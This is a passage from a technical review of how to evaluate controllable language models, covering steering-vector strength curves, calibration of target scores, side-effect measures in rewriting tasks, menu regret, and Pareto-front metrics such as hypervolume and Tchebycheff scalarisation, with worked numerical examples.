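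w·E[r₁] + (1 − w)·E[r₂] − β·KL

where E stands for the average over the model's responses. For a given prompt, the best distribution has a known form. It takes the starting model's probability for each response y and multiplies it by

exp( (w·r₁(y) + (1 − w)·r₂(y)) / β )

then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. When w changes, the average of any quantity under such a distribution changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the derivative of the exponent, which here is (r₁ − r₂)/β. For the first reward, that gives

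dE[r₁]/dw = ( Var(r₁) − Cov(r₁, r₂) ) / β

If the two rewards conflict, their covariance is negative and the expression is positive, so the control works as expected. But if r₂ is always twice r₁, the covariance is twice the variance of r₁ and the rate is −Var(r₁)/β, so raising the weight on r₁ lowers r₁.

Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start, r₁ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, r₂ is 0 for the first and 2 for the second, and β is 1. With all the weight on r₂, the model gives the second response a probability of 0.88. With all the weight on r₁, that probability falls to 0.73. Both rewards favour the second response, but r₂ favours it by twice as much. Moving weight to r₁ therefore shrinks the difference in reward between the responses while the penalty stays the same strength, and the model moves back towards its starting probabilities.

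The reversal happens whenever the covariance exceeds the variance of r₁, so exact doubling is only an extreme case. For example, a correlation of 0.6 is enough if the second reward has twice the standard deviation of the first. Objectives that mostly agree, such as the helpfulness and correctness ratings that Tsoi and Dönmez examined, are the ones at risk. Scaling the rewards to equal standard deviations prevents the reversal as long as they stay equal, because the covariance then can't exceed the variance of either reward. Training changes the standard deviations, though, so rewards that start out equally scaled may still produce a reversal at some settings.

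The joint inequality still holds with the penalty, because the penalty doesn't depend on the weights and its terms cancel when the two starting inequalities are added. That makes (w − w′)·(J − J′) ≥ 0 the better test of whether a weight-reading model follows its weights, and a tester can compute it from the existing sweep. However, a model that never changes also passes, since it gives zero for every pair. The test also applies only to the rewards used in training, so even a perfect optimiser may fail if the tester scores the responses with a different reward model.

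A slider marked "helpfulness" that makes answers less helpful when it goes up is confusing to users, even if the derivation allows the reversal. The derivation still helps in choosing a fix, because a reversal that violates the joint inequality calls for better training, while one that satisfies it calls for rescaled rewards or a different kind of control.

### Strength settings and the fitted slope

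No such theory covers the strength of an added vector, because nobody trained the model to respond to it, so researchers measure the response curve directly. Braun (2025) did this for Llama 2 7B Chat in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each set covering one behaviour. A question on short-sightedness, for example, offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Braun built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

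The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For each question, Braun subtracted the logit of the answer that doesn't show the behaviour from the logit of the answer that does. The average difference, m, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 gives a curve, and the slope of the best-fitting straight line through it is the steerability score. Since the strengths are symmetrical around zero, the slope is

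S = Σ α·m(α) / Σ α²

The slope measures the size of the effect, which a rank correlation does not. A vector that moves the logit difference by 2 per unit of strength has twice the slope of one that moves it by 1.

The slope and Spearman's correlation reveal little about the shape of the curve. Suppose the seven averages are −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 0.5. The control works well until the last step, when the behaviour falls below its level at a strength of 0.5. The slope is still 1.46, against 2 for a perfectly straight response, and Spearman's correlation is 0.89, so a user couldn't tell from either number that the top setting is a mistake. This shape is common because, as the last section described, personality traits in longer responses usually peak at a low or moderate strength and then fade. A tester should plot the curve, report the strength at which it peaks, and apply the test of direction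 only up to that point.

The slope can also rise without changing the model's usual answer. If the logit difference goes from −6 to −3, a large change, the probability of choosing the short-sighted answer over the alternative rises from about 0.2% to 5%. The model still nearly always picks the delayed 100 dollars.

The most serious problem with the average is that it can hide questions on which the control does the opposite of what the user asked. For example, if a vector raises the difference by 2 on 70 questions out of 100 and lowers it by 1 on the other 30, the average rises by 1.1 and the control appears to work. Braun therefore separately records the share of questions on which adding the vector moves the difference the wrong way.

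Braun reports that Tan and colleagues, who introduced the slope measure, found that a significant portion of inputs moved in the direction opposite to the one requested, in both Llama 2 and Qwen 14B. This was partly because the models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even though the training examples were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other. Extra instructions in the prompt, whether they supported or opposed the behaviour, consistently made the steering vectors less effective.

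Braun found that two properties of the examples used to build a vector predicted how reliably it steered. Steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. A developer can check both quickly before any sweep and avoid testing a vector that has little chance of working.

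The same concern applies to weights, tags and target scores. The pairwise score, the ordering score and the correlations reported above all begin by averaging, so any of them can be perfect while behaviour moves the wrong way on many prompts. These reversals are harder to count in free text than in multiple-choice questions, where Braun could read the logits directly, with no randomness. A model that writes whole answers gives a different one each time, and two answers to the same prompt at the same setting can differ by more than the control's effect. A tester therefore has to draw several responses per prompt at each setting and count only the reversals that are larger than the variation within a setting.

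## Whether the size of the change matches the setting

A control can move behaviour in the right direction but too far or not far enough. When the setting is a target value, a tester can compare the achieved score with it. When the setting is a set of preference weights, the tester has to calculate how much less weighted reward the user got than the best outcome would have given.

### Requested and achieved scores

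To test a target value, a tester requests a series of scores, averages the scores of the responses to each request, and plots the achieved scores against the requested ones. A perfect control produces the diagonal. The tester can also fit a straight line,

achieved = a + b × requested

where the slope b should be 1 and the offset a should be 0. A further summary is the mean absolute error, the average distance between requested and achieved scores, whichever is higher.

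Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, altered a model's activations to make it express a trait, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the trait from 0 to 100. When they set target sycophancy levels of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for Qwen3-8B, the responses averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. The mean absolute error is 3.55, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.11 and an offset of −8.8. The steep slope compensates for the negative offset at high targets, so the average is almost exact at 80 but 7 points too low at 20.

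Each of these measures can miss errors. A control that always lands 10 points too high has a perfect slope of 1. A control that always returns 50 has a slope of 0, but its mean absolute error is only 10 if the tester requests only 40 and 60. Averages can also hide errors in individual responses, because those that are too high cancel out those that are too low. *Output-Space Search* (2026) therefore plots averages against the diagonal and also reports how often a response landed within 0.05 of its target.

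### Compression towards the middle

The most common fault in these curves may be a slope well below 1. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write in a requested emotional tone. They used two scales from −1 to 1, one for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and one for arousal (how energetic it is). The slope was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. A request for the most positive tone, 1, produced a valence of about 0.19. Requested and achieved valence still correlated at 0.94, so a test of direction alone would have shown little sign of a problem.

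The choice of requests affects the measured error just as much. For valence requests of at least 0.9 in either direction, the mean absolute error was 0.75. For targets taken from ordinary text, the average distance from the target, over both scales, was only 0.092. Ordinary text is mostly neutral, so a model whose output stays close to neutral scores well on these targets.

Kim and Khalid trace the compression to the way they trained the model. For each prompt and target, they sampled several responses from the original model, scored them, and trained the model to prefer the ones closer to the target. But the original model rarely wrote anything extreme. The most extreme response to a prompt averaged about 0.22 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. Training with a target of 1 could therefore teach the model to prefer a response scoring 0.2 to one scoring 0.1, but it rarely included responses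 that scored near 1.

Spreading the training targets evenly over the scale raised the valence slope to 0.33. Sampling more candidate responses, with more randomness, raised it to 0.40 on Llama and 0.44 on Qwen3-8B. The arousal slope on Llama averaged 0.14 and varied widely between training runs, because even the larger pool contained few energetic responses. Replacing the written target with a learned embedding didn't help, which also suggests that the slope is limited by the candidates rather than the format of the request.

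The scorer could cause part of the compression. A scorer trained on mostly neutral text tends to underrate extremes, and Kim and Khalid relied on a single collection of rated text. They found the same undershoot with a second scoring model, but they didn't ask human readers how strong the emotion seemed.

### Correcting the scale afterwards

If the curve rises steadily, a developer can use it to find the strength that should give a requested score. Jin and colleagues measured trait scores at a series of strengths on ten questions per trait and fitted a curve that never falls. For a requested score of 60, they looked up the strength at which the curve reached 60, then tested that strength on ten other questions. Over seven traits, the mean error was 6.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.2 for Qwen3-8B and 4.7 for Gemma 3 4B.

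Those errors cover only the requests that fell within each curve's range: 22 of 28 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. Gemma has the lowest error, but on only half the requests. A fair report gives both the error and the number of requests it covers, because a developer can lower the error by declaring more targets out of range.

The lookup also becomes outdated when the model changes. After Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen controller further, the strength their lookup selected for a sycophancy of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. They remeasured the curve before using the updated version.

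*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) describes a simpler correction for length. The model's texts came out too short, especially at easier reading levels, so the system prompts the model for more words than the user wants. The system still checks the result against the user's target, since checking against the inflated one would reject texts of the right length. A text passes if its length is between 90% and 120% of the user's target.

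No lookup can extend the range. If a model's valence peaks at 0.19, asking for more than 1 is unlikely to make it cheerful.

### Weights ask for the best outcome

"70% harmless" is not a request for a harmlessness score of 70. Model A, the perfect one of the four imaginary models introduced earlier, scores 4 out of 10 on harmlessness at a weight of 0.25, 7 at 0.5 and 9 at 0.75. Someone who read those weights as targets of 2.5, 5 and 7.5 would find a mean absolute error of 1 point over the whole sweep, although A delivers the best outcome every time. (The test would suit a model like that of He and colleagues, whose training pulls the scores towards the weights.)

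A fair benchmark is the highest weighted reward that any attainable outcome offers at those weights. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* uses the term "convex coverage set" for a set of policies that includes a best one for every choice of weights. Regret against the true front is the average shortfall from that benchmark:

R_front = average over w of [ max over attainable J of w·J − w·J(w) ]

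For models A to D, it is 0, 5, 0.5 and 1.5.

For a language model, a tester has to estimate the true front, for example with a per-weight baseline, which trains a separate model for each weighting. Regret then depends on how well those models were trained, and it is negative if the steerable model beats them.

A different comparison avoids this problem. Suppose that a user at weights w could choose among all the outcomes that the same model produces at its other settings. That is the model's own menu, and the regret against it is

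R_menu = average over w of [ max over settings v of w·J(v) − w·J(w) ]

The first term, averaged, is expected utility, and the second is the inner product score. So regret against the menu is expected utility minus the inner product score, as long as both use the same weights.

| Model | Inner product score | Expected utility | Regret against own menu | Regret against true front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
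| A | 8.5 | 8.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3.5 | 8.5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

At a harmlessness weight of 0, model B returns (10, 0), which is worth 0 to that user. With the weight set to 1, it returns (0, 10), which is worth 10 to the same user, so the loss is 10. The losses at the five settings are 10, 2.5, 0, 2.5 and 10, which average 5.

The regret left after subtracting the menu regret comes from outcomes missing from the menu. It is 0.5 for C and 1.5 for D. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) discusses this kind of shortfall under the names maximum and expected utility loss. Those measures compare the front with the agent's set of outcomes, so they don't show whether each setting produces the right outcome.

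Menu regret detects a fault that rank correlation can't. The model that treats each weight w as w² puts every outcome in the right order, but at a setting of 0.5 it returns (4, 9), which is worth 6.5 to a user with that weight. A setting of about 0.71 returns (7, 7), which is worth 7 to the same user. The menu regret at 0.5 is therefore 0.5, as long as the sweep includes a setting near 0.71. Zero menu regret at every setting also guarantees the joint inequality from the last section, because no user would do better with the outcome from another setting.

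*PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) both steer language models with preference weights. They report hypervolume and the inner product score, and treat a higher inner product score as a closer match to the user's preferences, although better general quality also raises it. Anyone who has run such a sweep over preference weights can calculate menu regret from the same data.

One of its two weaknesses is that D passes, because D offers only one option and so no user could do better by choosing another. A tester can catch this by comparing the inner product score with the score if everyone used the best single setting. That second score would be 7.0 for A, 6.5 for C and 7.0 for D, so the control adds 1.5 points for A, 1.5 for C and nothing for D.

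The other weakness is that noise inflates the menu regret, because the maximum in the formula tends to pick a setting that scored high by chance. In a sweep of eleven settings, a model that ignored its setting would show a menu regret of about 1.6 standard errors, if the errors were independent. The tester can remove this bias by picking the best setting on half of the prompts and calculating the regret on the other half.

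### Cosine similarity and the scale of the rewards

Some papers instead measure the cosine similarity between the weights and the rewards. The last section showed that an agent can score well on this measure without reading the weights. The measure also treats the weights as a target ratio for the rewards and ignores how large the rewards are. At a harmlessness weight of 0.75, the outcome (3, 1) gets a cosine of 1 because its rewards are in the same ratio as the weights. The best outcome, (9, 4), gets 0.995, although it beats (3, 1) on both objectives and has a weighted total of 7.75 rather than 2.5.

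The angle also depends on where the reward scale has its zero, which is arbitrary for a reward model. Over the sweep, A's average cosine is 0.998 and D's is 0.84. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change either model's behaviour, but it lowers A's average to 0.94 and leaves D's the same. Neither model's regret changes, because the added points cancel in the subtraction.

Rescaling each reward to run from 0 to 1 sets the zero point, but the result then depends on which values define the range. De las Heras Molins and colleagues took the lowest and highest values from all the agents in a game, so an agent's cosine could change when another agent joined the comparison.

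Percentages of reward also depend on where zero is set. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the share of weights at which utility falls below 90% of a baseline's. This is useful because an average can hide a few badly served users. D would fail at two of the five weights, where it earns 7 out of a possible 10. But if 30 were added to every score, 7 out of 10 would become 37 out of 40, and D would pass at those weights.

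Stretching a reward is different from shifting it, because it changes what the weights mean. If a developer multiplies the second reward by c, a weight of w on the first has the same effect as a weight of

w′ = w / (w + c(1 − w))

had before. With c = 2, a setting of 0.5 now behaves like the old 0.33, and a user who wants the old balance has to enter 0.67. A model that adapts perfectly to the new scale has no regret on it, but it does have regret on the old one. A developer who offers weights should therefore state how the rewards were scaled, and keep the scaling fixed when a new reward model comes in.

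### Separating the wrong amount from the wrong change

The right amount of one quality isn't enough if other qualities change along with it. The rewriting test by Chang and colleagues measures both problems. They took texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television synopses, and measured four attributes with fixed formulas:

| Attribute | Measure | Raw value at 0 | Raw value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
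| Reading difficulty | Flesch-Kincaid school grade | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Heylighen-Dewaele score, based on parts of speech | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Variety of vocabulary | How long the text runs before words repeat too often | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Word count | 78 | 1,509 |

The main test paired each of 64 source texts with 32 goals, for 2,048 goals in all. Each goal changed three of the four attributes by between 0.1 and 0.7 and left the fourth alone. Chang and colleagues sampled the goals evenly, so that rare requests, such as "more formal but shorter", counted as much as common ones.

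Let z₀ be the four values of the source text, z* the goal and ẑ the result. The steering error is the straight-line distance ‖z* − ẑ‖. To split it, draw the requested movement from z₀ to z*, and divide the remaining gap, z* − ẑ, into a part p that lies along this movement and a part q at right angles to it. Then

miscalibration = ‖p‖ / ‖z* − z₀‖

side-effect score = ‖q‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Suppose a text starts with a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.5. The user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 and no change in formality, and the result has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, because the text covered three quarters of the requested distance. The text moved 0.42 in total, and the unrequested change in formality was 0.3, so the side-effect score, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is 0.3/0.42,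 or 0.71.

Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 when levels were chosen at random for each attribute. The model's median side-effect score, which is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual movements, was 0.718, so a typical rewrite was about 46 degrees off the requested direction. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B, but the side-effect score hardly improved.

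The name "side effect" is slightly misleading. Suppose a user asks for a text to be 0.4 longer and 0.4 more formal, and the model only makes it 0.4 longer. The side-effect score is again 0.71, even though the model changed nothing the user wanted left alone. Since every goal in the main test involved three attributes, the 0.718 reflects both unrequested changes and uneven progress on requested ones.

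As a side effect, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read. Steering was less accurate when requests went against this tendency. The median steering error was 0.535 when reading difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions, compared with 0.404 when they had to move together.

### Attempts to reduce the error

Better prompts mainly brought the size of the change closer to the setting. The median miscalibration of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when the prompt gave specific editing instructions and did not tell the model to leave everything else unchanged. The side effects remained severe under every prompt.

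Best-of-N sampling, which generates N rewrites and keeps the one closest to the goal, worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt. So the model could produce better rewrites but rarely did. Beyond four attempts, each doubling of N lowered the error by at most 0.031.

Chang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, on a simpler task with only reading difficulty and formality. Each request named one of them, so here the side-effect score does measure unrequested change. These are means on 1,024 test goals:

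| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts, untrained | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

The untrained model's side-effect score is low partly because the model copied the source text on 13% of the prompts, which produces no side effects but a miscalibration of 1. After training on the full steering error, the model stopped copying and the size of its changes matched the setting much better, while its side-effect score rose slightly. A tester needs both scores because training on either one made the other worse, as the last two rows show.

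In one example, the trained model was asked to make a news story less formal. It changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted" and added filler. The formality score dropped by 17.3 points, as intended. But the filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, and the reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6 as a side effect.

Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two attributes more independent. Before training, the mean side-effect score was 0.330 for requests to move them in opposite directions and 0.216 for requests to move them together, a gap of 0.114. After training, the gap was 0.005. However, it closed mainly because side effects got worse for requests to move the attributes together, where the score rose to 0.322. The score for opposite directions fell only to 0.317.

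Added vectors need a different reference point because there is no source text to compare with. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) runs the same prompts through the steered and unsteered models and takes the difference in scores at every steering strength. The scores cover language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often went in only one direction, so steering one behaviour could change a second even when steering the second didn't change the first. Testing one direction therefore isn't a substitute for testing the other. Ong and colleagues could largely predict the effects from the target behaviour and the unsteered model's activations, which could help a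 tester decide what to measure.

### How much is "slightly"?

The rewriting test states its goals with words like "slightly" and "much", which have no agreed size, so a model might make a reasonable change and still get a poor score. Chang and colleagues address this with the scoring bands mentioned earlier, which have boundaries at 0.2 and 0.5. Changes of 0.25 and 0.45, for example, both satisfy a plain request for "longer".

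This removes errors within a band, but the bands are debatable. On the length scale, 0.2 is 286 words and 0.5 is about 716, so "slightly longer" for a 150-word post covers anything up to 436 words. A model that took "longer" to mean 250 words would count as falling short, though many readers would be happy with the result. The sizes assigned to these words also determine the direction of the requested movement when a request combines them, as in "slightly longer and much more formal", and so affect the side-effect score. Ambiguity can't explain everything, though, because giving the model a scale from 1 to 10 improved results only slightly, and a request that doesn't mention formality gives the model no reason to change it.

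Later experiments measured how models interpret such words. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, with one of ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", before "more". The model then set the share of time to spend on it. It typically chose 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", 45% for "moderately", and 70% for "drastically". The ten words produced only five different typical values.

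When Tabach also stated the current share, that share affected the result more than the word did. At 75%, every word led to a typical new share of 80%. At 89%, "slightly" produced a small increase, but Claude changed nothing in all 30 runs with "considerably" and "substantially". Some of this is sensible, since there is little room above 89%. The results show that the words are unreliable settings, but not that the model misunderstands English, because people might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same, and Tabach didn't test them.

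*ColorRef* (Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a colour as a set of coordinates and asked for a change such as "somewhat more red", which makes the size of the step easy to measure. Qwen3-14B's typical steps towards red were 1.1 units for "a little", 6.8 for "somewhat" and 76.3 for "much". The order is right, but "much" is eleven times "somewhat". A step in the right direction leaves the colour further from the target than before if it is more than twice the distance needed. For example, if the target is 24 units away, a step of 76 overshoots it by 52.

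To fix this, Loyola and colleagues used the same kind of lookup as Jin and colleagues. They measured each model's typical step for each phrase on 32 colours, then chose the phrase whose step was closest to the change needed. On 128 new colours, Qwen3-14B's mean error was 6.86 with the lookup and 12.36 with a fixed rule for choosing phrases. Gemma 4 12B's was 5.89 with the lookup and 11.06 with the fixed rule. Most of the gain came from avoiding "much" when the target was 24 units away, and many of the smaller corrections were the same under both rules. For Gemma, the fixed rule did worse than giving only the direction and no amount, which produced an error of 8.36.

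In both experiments, the models did far better with numbers than with words. Claude set exact percentages correctly in every control run, and Qwen and Gemma came close to the target colour when told the exact change in coordinates, provided that they returned a readable answer. Since all three models could carry out a precise change, much of their error with words came from choosing its size. But a model can write down a percentage or a coordinate directly, whereas to reach a given formality score it has to produce a text that receives that score.

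## Whether every best trade-off can be reached

Suppose a fifth model, E, matches the perfect model A at harmlessness weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At a weight of 0 it returns (4, 9) instead of (0, 10), and at a weight of 1 it returns (9, 4) instead of (10, 0). Raising the weight never lowers E's harmlessness, and no user would do better at another of its settings. But E can't produce the most helpful or the most harmless outcome, so it fails on coverage. Most of the numbers researchers report about a front don't show this failure.

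### Measuring the gap

Let F be the set of distinct outcomes in a sweep that no other outcome dominates, and N their number. The general formula for hypervolume is

HV(F; z) = volume of the union of the boxes that stretch from z to each outcome J in F

where z is a reference point that is no better than any outcome on any objective.

Sparsity, the average squared gap between neighbouring outcomes along the front, is

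sparsity = Σ ‖Jᵢ − Jᵢ₊₁‖² / (N − 1)

A's squared distances are 17, 13, 13 and 17, which average 15. E has only the two 13s. Spacing is the standard deviation of dᵢ, the distance from each outcome to its nearest neighbour:

spacing = √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / N )

For A, these distances are 4.12 for the two end outcomes and 3.61 for the three in between, so the spacing is 0.25. For E, all three distances are 3.61, so the spacing is 0. A densely and evenly filled front scores low on both measures and gives users finer choices.

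Expected utility, from the last section, is the average over w of the highest w·J in F. A tester can also count the settings whose outcome no other setting dominates.

Generational distance, in its simplest form, is the average distance from each outcome in F to the nearest point of a reference front R. Inverted generational distance is the average distance from each point of R to the nearest outcome in F. If A's five outcomes serve as R, E's generational distance is 0 because all of E's outcomes are on the front. Its inverted generational distance is 1.65 because (0, 10) and (10, 0) are each 4.12 away from E's nearest outcome.

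| Measure | Better when | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Higher | 65 | 65 |
| Sparsity | Lower | 15 | 13 |
| Spacing | Lower | 0.25 | 0 |
| Expected utility | Higher | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Non-dominated settings | Higher | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Generational distance | Lower | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted generational distance | Lower | 0 | 1.65 |

When the ends of the front are missing, only expected utility and inverted distance get worse, while sparsity and spacing improve. The same happens with real models. When Xie and colleagues traded helpfulness against harmlessness, Rewards-in-Context had the lowest hypervolume of four methods (0.45) and the best sparsity (0.07), while their own method had the highest hypervolume (1.24) and the worst sparsity (0.33). They point out that better fronts are usually wider, with larger gaps, and they use sparsity and spacing only when the main measures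 are very close.

The count of non-dominated settings has a different flaw. Equal outcomes don't dominate each other, so model D, which returns (7, 7) at every setting, gets a perfect score. The count is still useful because hypervolume ignores bad settings. If A had five more settings that all returned (1, 1), its hypervolume would stay at 65, but only half of its settings would be non-dominated. Jiang and colleagues report the proportion because an agent that lands near the front only some of the time can still have a high hypervolume. They add that a high proportion with a low hypervolume can mean that training got stuck in a local optimum.

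### Where hypervolume starts counting

The choice of reference point can change which of two models has the larger hypervolume. Suppose another model reaches only the two extremes, (0, 10) and (10, 0). From (0, 0), D scores 49 and the other model scores 0. From (−10, −10), D scores 17 × 17, or 289, and the other model scores 300. Both reference points are acceptable. A reference point close to the outcomes gives most of the weight to the middle of the front, and moving it farther away gives more weight to the ends.

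In practice the reference point is often close to the worst values. De las Heras Molins and colleagues rescaled every reward to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 beyond the worst values. With those settings, D would score 0.64 and the model with the two extremes would score 0.21. They note two known limitations of the measure, its bias towards central regions and its sensitivity to how the rewards are normalised.

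Scaling also affects the size of the scores. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) multiplied the outputs of their own reward models by 5 to match the scale of an existing one. With two objectives, this makes a hypervolume measured from zero 25 times as large. Every method's score changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but a hypervolume of 900 in one paper and 0.9 in another can describe equally good fronts. A ranking by sparsity, however, can change if a developer multiplies only one reward by 10, because squared gaps along that reward then count 100 times as much.

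None of these measures records which setting produced which outcome, so A and the backwards model B score the same on all of them.

### Outcomes that no weight selects

Some outcomes on the Pareto front aren't the best at any weight, so even a perfect optimiser of the weighted sum will never return them.

Suppose the only attainable outcomes are (10, 1), (1, 10) and (5, 5). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With a weight of w on the first objective they are worth

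1 + 9w,  10 − 9w  and  5

The larger of the first two values is smallest at w = 0.5, where it is 5.5. The outcome (5, 5) has a value of 5 at every weight, so it is never the best. Yet adding it to the other two raises the hypervolume from 19 to 35, because its box covers a 4-by-4 square that the boxes under (10, 1) and (1, 10) do not.

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain the problem geometrically. All outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding the line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an attainable outcome. If the front bulges outwards, the line can be made to stop at any point on it by choosing the right slope. But if the front has a dent, the line stops at one side of the dent or the other whatever its slope, so no weights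 select the outcomes inside it.

Whether the missing outcome, (5, 5), matters depends on what users want. Expected utility, averaged over weights in steps of 0.25, is 8.2 with or without it, because a user whose preferences are a weighted sum of the objectives would never choose it. But (5, 5) is the only outcome that meets the needs of a user who requires at least 4 on both objectives. Weights can't express that requirement, so a developer who offers only weights is assuming that no user has it.

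Das and Dennis also explain why evenly spaced weights needn't give evenly spaced outcomes, even on a front without dents. Take the gently curved front

J₂ = 10 − J₁ − 0.01 J₁²

which runs from (0, 10) to about (9.2, 0). The best outcome at weight w is the point where the front falls by w/(1 − w) for each unit of J₁. That rate goes only from 1 at the left end to 1.18 at the right, so every trade-off between the ends belongs to a weight between 0.50 and 0.54. A sweep in steps of 0.1 finds the two ends and nothing else. Before concluding that a model can't reach the middle, a tester who sees such a jump should add settings on either side of it.

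### Filling the dent by chance

Zhong and colleagues argue that the set of average scores a language model can attain has no dents. If one model averages (10, 1) and another averages (1, 10), a third can behave like the first with probability p and like the second otherwise. Its average is p(10, 1) + (1 − p)(1, 10). When p is a half, this is (5.5, 5.5), which is better than (5, 5) on both scores. In the same way, every point on the straight line between two attainable averages is attainable, so every outcome on the front is the best for some set of weights. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the optimum at every weight.

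The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that a user can easily select a particular mixture. At equal weights, all the mixtures of (10, 1) and (1, 10) have a weighted sum of 5.5, so a setting of 0.5 doesn't pick out any one of them. At 0.51, (10, 1) alone has the highest weighted sum. The penalty for drifting from the starting model breaks the tie, but only weakly. Suppose the starting model gives a (10, 1) response and a (1, 10) response equally often, and the penalty strength β is 0.1. By the formula from the section on direction, the share of (10, 1) responses after training is 50% at a weight of 0.5, 86% at 0.51 and 97% at 0.52, so almost the whole range of mixtures lies within a few hundredths of 0.5.

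With a mixture, someone who asks a risky question at equal weights gets either a full answer or a refusal, never a compromise between them. If the starting model also wrote a careful partial answer worth (5, 5) a third of the time, training at equal weights would cut that answer's share to about 0.3%, because it scores 5 and the two extremes score 5.5. A mixture may be as good as a compromise for a company that cares about an aggregate over a million replies, such as their average length, but it isn't good enough when each reply has to meet a requirement, such as being both safe and useful. To distinguish a mixture from a compromise, a tester can count the responses that score at least 4 on both objectives. All responses meet that threshold if each is worth (5, 5), while none in the mixture do, even though the mixture has the better average.

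### Penalising the largest shortfall

Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the weighted sum with a formula that can reach into a dent. The developer first names an ideal point z*, made up of the best attainable score on each objective. The model then minimises its largest weighted shortfall:

minimise over J  [ max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ* − Jᵢ) ]

With an ideal point of (10, 10) and equal weights, (10, 1) falls short by 0 and 9, so its largest weighted shortfall is 4.5. The same is true of (1, 10). The outcome (5, 5) falls short by 5 on both, so its largest weighted shortfall is only 2.5. It is the best of the three at every weight between 5/14 and 9/14 (about 0.36 to 0.64). More generally, every outcome on the front is best, or tied for best, for some weights.

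The formula has drawbacks that the weighted sum doesn't. It requires an ideal point, and the highest reward a language model could earn is hard to know, which is why Zhong and colleagues found the method less suitable for reinforcement learning. A bad guess can change which outcome is selected. If the developer in the example put the best first score at 20 instead of 10, equal weights would select (10, 1), whose largest shortfall is now 10, against 15 for (5, 5). The formula can also give an outcome the same score as a better one. With more weight on the first objective, (5, 5) and (5, 6) tie, because only the larger weighted shortfall counts and both have the same one. And since only the worst objective counts at any moment, training can switch abruptly from one objective to the other. Jiang and colleagues use a smoothed version to approximate dented fronts.

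The weights also mean something different under Tchebycheff. With weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, a shortfall in harmlessness counts as much as a shortfall in helpfulness four times as large. A tester therefore has to score the model with the formula it was built for. At equal weights, for example, (5, 5) has a regret of 0.5 under the weighted sum, even though a Tchebycheff control should return exactly that point.

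### Training for hypervolume

A developer could also train without weights and aim directly for a wide front. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called HaM. The method produces several models, five by default, and the user picks one after seeing what they do, rather than stating a preference beforehand. To save memory, the models share nearly all their parameters and differ mainly in the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into next-token probabilities.

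Training maximises the hypervolume of all five together. For two models with scores (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), it is

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) × min(b₁, b₂)

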